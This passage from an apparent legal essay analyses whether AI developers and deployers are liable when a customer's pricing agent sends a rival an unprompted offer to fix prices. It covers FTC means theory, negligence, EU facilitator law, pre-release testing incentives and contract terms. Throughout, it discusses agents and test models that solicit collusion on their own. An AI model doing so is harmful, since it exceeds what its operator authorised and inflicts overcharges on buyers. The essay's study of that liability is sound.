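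A June 2026 class action will be an early test. It accuses petrol station operators, including Marathon and Circle K, of colluding through pricing software called Kalibrate, which the plaintiffs call the "central nervous system for a conspiracy" (Rico, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* notes that they sued only under the Cartwright Act. They allege that the software gave the stations access to confidential information, so a ruling for them would do little to settle whether a developer that shares no data is liable. New York's law, in force since December 2025, is narrower still, covering only residential rents and only software that gathers information from two or more landlords before recommending terms to them.

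### Supplying the means

Under section 5, a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive the public, even if it deceives nobody itself. The FTC used this theory in 2024 against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could draft customer reviews. The tool added details that users had not typed, so a posted review would probably be false. At least 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 drafts, according to a dissent in the Federal Register (2024). Rytr settled and agreed to stop selling any service for writing reviews.

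The FTC had not alleged that anyone posted one of the drafts. McDowell and Gorecki (2024) observed in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* that this was unusual, because the agency normally pairs this kind of claim with an actual deception. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC voted 2-0 to cancel the settlement.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* does not abandon the theory. It accepts that a supplier can be liable in at least three situations:

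- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material that a seller then uses.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate section 5.

The second situation doesn't apply, because a general model has many honest uses. The first comes closer, because the developer's model does write the unlawful message. But a developer never sees most of what its model writes, whereas a supplier of marketing material knows what the material says. The third situation remains, and its standard, "reason to know", is fairly low. A developer whose model repeatedly wrote floor emails in tests has some reason to know that customers' agents will send them. It doesn't know which customers' agents will do so, though, and the customers themselves may not know either.

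The order quotes an earlier dissent by Ferguson, who said the theory against Rytr would equally condemn makers of pencils, paper and printers. That argument is weaker for an agent, which can write to a competitor without being asked, than for a tool that does what its user asks. The FTC could argue that a product that solicits collusion unprompted has a defect that a pencil can't have.

A more basic weakness of the precedents is that they concern deception. Section 5 bans deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition in separate phrases, and the FTC doesn't appear to have applied the means theory to an invitation to collude. Its current leaders seem unlikely to try. They cancelled the Rytr order partly because it burdened AI innovation. Meador, who wants the FTC to make more use of its power over unfair competition, voted to cancel it.

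A developer would be much easier to pursue for a false promise about its agent. The FTC says it will still act against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. If a developer advertises that its agent "never discusses prices with competitors" after seeing the agent discuss them in tests, the agency could challenge the advertisement without having to prove anything about a cartel.

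### Negligence and defective products

A negligence claim does not require proof of an agreement or knowledge. The buyers would argue that the developer should have foreseen the floor email, could have trained the model not to send it, and carelessly failed to. AB 316 would stop a developer in California from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously.

The obstacle to a negligence claim against the developer is that the buyers lost only money, by paying too much for drinks, and US courts generally refuse negligence damages for purely financial harm. In 2019, the California Supreme Court ruled against businesses near Los Angeles that had lost trade when a huge gas leak drove residents away. Without physical injury or property damage, the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence, however careless the gas company had been.

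Courts limit these claims because financial losses can spread with no clear end. When a shop closes, its suppliers lose orders and then spend less themselves. That reason is weaker for an overcharge, which falls on identifiable buyers and is easy to calculate. But judges might also object that the buyers are using negligence claims to get around the limits Congress put on antitrust claims.

Product liability has the same problem. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, which suggests that courts may treat some AI systems as products. Product liability is meant to compensate for harms like death, but when a product causes its buyer only financial loss, US courts usually limit the buyer to claims under its contract with the seller.

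The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and a person can claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But it compensates only for death and injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Pure economic loss does not trigger liability, according to its preamble, and companies can't claim under the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

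### Facilitators in the EU

EU competition law already covers companies that help a cartel from outside the market. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, sold no chemicals, but it organised meetings for producers of heat stabilisers (additives used in plastics), collected their sales data and offered to mediate their disagreements. The European Commission fined it €348,000 for its part in two cartels, and the European Court of Justice upheld the fines in October 2015.

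The Court's adviser, Advocate General Wahl, had recommended cancelling the fines. He reasoned that competition law protects the pressure that firms put on one another, and that a consultancy puts no such pressure on chemical producers. The Court replied that nothing in Article 101 limits it to firms active in the affected market. If it were limited in that way, a cartel could avoid fines for its administration by outsourcing that work to a company outside the market.

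To hold a facilitator liable, an authority has to show that the facilitator intended to contribute to the cartel's common aims. It also has to show that the facilitator knew what the members were doing, or could reasonably have foreseen it and was prepared to accept the risk. Pre-release tests might show that a developer could have foreseen the collusion, but they do little to show intent, because a developer that sells the same model to bakeries, law firms and schools isn't trying to help two drinks sellers raise their prices.

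AC-Treuhand was different because the producers paid it specifically to help their cartels work. A developer would come closer to its position if it ran a private channel for its customers' agents, sent them reports on who had kept to an agreed price, and carried on after seeing what they were discussing. A developer liable in this way could not defend itself by arguing that the loss was only financial, because EU law entitles anyone harmed by a cartel to full compensation.

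### What training choices prove

Three hypothetical developers each have a model that sent the floor email from a customer's shop. The first developer trained its model to earn money in simulated shops and never checked how the model earned it. The second ran a hundred simulated shops before release, found offers to fix prices in twenty of them, and released the model without telling anyone about the offers. The third got the same result, trained the model to refuse, tested it again and found one offer in a hundred shops.

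| Route | Rewarded profit alone | Found offers and released anyway | Trained against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a cartel | No sign that it knew of a plan | Knew of a risk but joined no plan | Evidence that it wanted no part in one |
| Supplying the means | Possible if published tests gave it reason to know | The strongest case, but a new use of the theory | Weak |
| Negligence, if a court allows claims for lost money | It should have tested | Strong evidence of carelessness | Good evidence of care |
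| EU facilitator | Unlikely | Foresight, but little sign of intent | Very unlikely |
| False advertising | Depends on what it promised | Serious if it called the model safe | Low if it disclosed the remaining failure |

Rewarding a model for profit is weak evidence that its developer wanted cartels, because nearly every business wants software that makes money. That holds even though experiments suggest that training can teach a model whatever behavior its simulated rivals make profitable. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Grokster*, a 2005 case about software that people used to share copyrighted music. It held that the companies could be liable because they had promoted illegal copying, but said that merely failing to prevent it would not have been enough. An advertisement that read "Stop your rivals undercutting you" would be much stronger evidence of a developer's purpose than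 its choice of reward.

The second developer has more specific knowledge. If a thousand customers use its model in similar shops, it should expect about two hundred of them to send an offer, so in ordinary terms its product is practically certain to solicit collusion. But the developer doesn't know of any particular offer, and knowing that some customers will break the law is different from taking part.

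In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowing a terrorist group used their services was not enough to make social media companies liable for aiding its attack. The developer could rely on that case, but the social media companies carried messages that other people wrote, whereas the developer's own model wrote the email.

Training against cartels is the best evidence of care, but it also hurts the developer in court because it proves that the developer foresaw the problem. The third developer also knows that about ten shops in a thousand may still send an offer. It can reduce this risk by telling customers what its tests found and advising them to hold emails to rivals for approval. The warning shifts some responsibility to customers, who can no longer say that the email was unforeseeable.

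If the developer retrains the model only after a customer complains, US evidence rules give it some protection, because a plaintiff can't use a later repair to prove that the earlier product was defective or that its maker was careless. If Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 to reject cartels, it could therefore say so without a plaintiff using the statement to prove that it was negligent with Opus 5. The rule does not cover tests that a developer ran before the harm occurred.

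### Would liability discourage testing?

If courts penalise developers for what their tests reveal, developers have a financial reason not to test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model will offer to fix prices. A test costs $100,000, retraining costs $1 million and solves the problem, and a faulty model will lead to $10 million in claims. If developers pay only for dangers they knew about, skipping the test costs nothing. Testing costs $600,000 on average, which is the price of the test plus a 50% chance of having to retrain, so a developer that cares only about money won't test.

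This serious problem affects how people write as well as what they test. Engineers who expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read their report may describe a cartel as "cooperative pricing behaviour", or ask the company's lawyers to commission the test in the hope of keeping it confidential. Customers and regulators would then learn less about the models.

The best reply is to hold developers liable for dangers they should have known about, as well as those they knew about. Skipping the test in the example would then cost $5 million on average, so spending $600,000 instead would save money. The Supreme Court used the same reasoning in *Hydrolevel*, the boiler code case. By this standard, the first developer is careless for not testing and the second for releasing the model without a warning, so testing is not what makes either one liable.

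A court would still have to decide how much testing is enough, since a developer could run a few games, find nothing and claim to have been careful. Requiring a standard number of runs, or tests by an outside body, would make that claim harder to abuse. Because courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, legislators would probably have to create the duty to test.

Cartel law has also long rewarded people who provide evidence against themselves. The Danish kiosk owner and the Lithuanian agency that reported the discount cap both received immunity. A legislature could offer something similar to developers that promptly send bad test results to their customers and the competition authority. It would need to limit the offer to developers that also try to fix the model, because otherwise a company could get immunity just by briefly disclosing the problem.

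Andon Labs has publicly described the problem, so even a developer that runs no tests can't easily claim ignorance of it. A deployer can't easily do so either once a quick search would turn up the results for the model it rents.

### Who bears the loss

If the rival accepts the floor email and the buyers collect their $5,760 in triple damages from the drinks company, the company can't make anyone else pay a share. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a customer sued a concrete manufacturer for fixing prices, and the manufacturer tried to make three alleged partners share any damages. The Supreme Court held unanimously that federal antitrust law gives defendants no right of contribution, meaning they can't recover part of the damages from others who caused the same harm.

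Supporters of the rule say the prospect of paying everyone's share deters firms from joining cartels and encourages them to settle early. Opponents answer that it lets the worst offender escape while a minor one pays, and that it puts heavy pressure to settle on a defendant that might have won. The Court thought Congress should weigh these arguments, and Congress has left the general rule in place.

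The rule would apply to the developer even if it had been the hub of the cartel. If the developer settled with the buyers for $1,000, a court would subtract that from the trebled damages, and the drinks company could still owe up to $4,760. In the EU, a company that has paid more than its share can recover the excess from the other infringers, according to their relative responsibility. A developer that broke no competition law isn't an infringer, so it would owe nothing under the EU rule either.

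In the United States, the contract between the deployer and the developer largely decides who pays. Developers' standard business terms have commonly made customers responsible for how they use the model, and limited the developer's liability to about what the customer paid over the past year. If the drinks company spent $300 on the model, such a cap would leave it at least $5,460 short. Many developers also offer an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's losses from certain claims, but these are typically copyright claims. Some terms require the customer to indemnify the developer, so if the buyers sued the developer, the drinks company might have to pay the developer's legal costs.

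These terms bind only the companies that accepted them, so buyers and the FTC can still sue the developer if they have a valid claim. A court may also refuse to enforce an indemnity that lets a deliberate price fixer pass its damages to someone else, because damages are meant to deter price fixing. That objection is weaker when the owner was asleep and nobody at her company knew about the email.

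Economists often recommend placing a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Here both parties have a cheap precaution, since the developer can retrain the model once for all its customers and the deployer can stop its agent from writing to rivals. Standard terms put nearly all of the loss on the deployer, so the developer has less reason to retrain the model. A supermarket chain could negotiate better terms, such as access to the developer's test results, a promise that the developer has tested the model for cartel offers, and an agreement that the developer will pay part of any damages if that promise is false. The owner of a single drinks machine will probably have to accept the standard terms.
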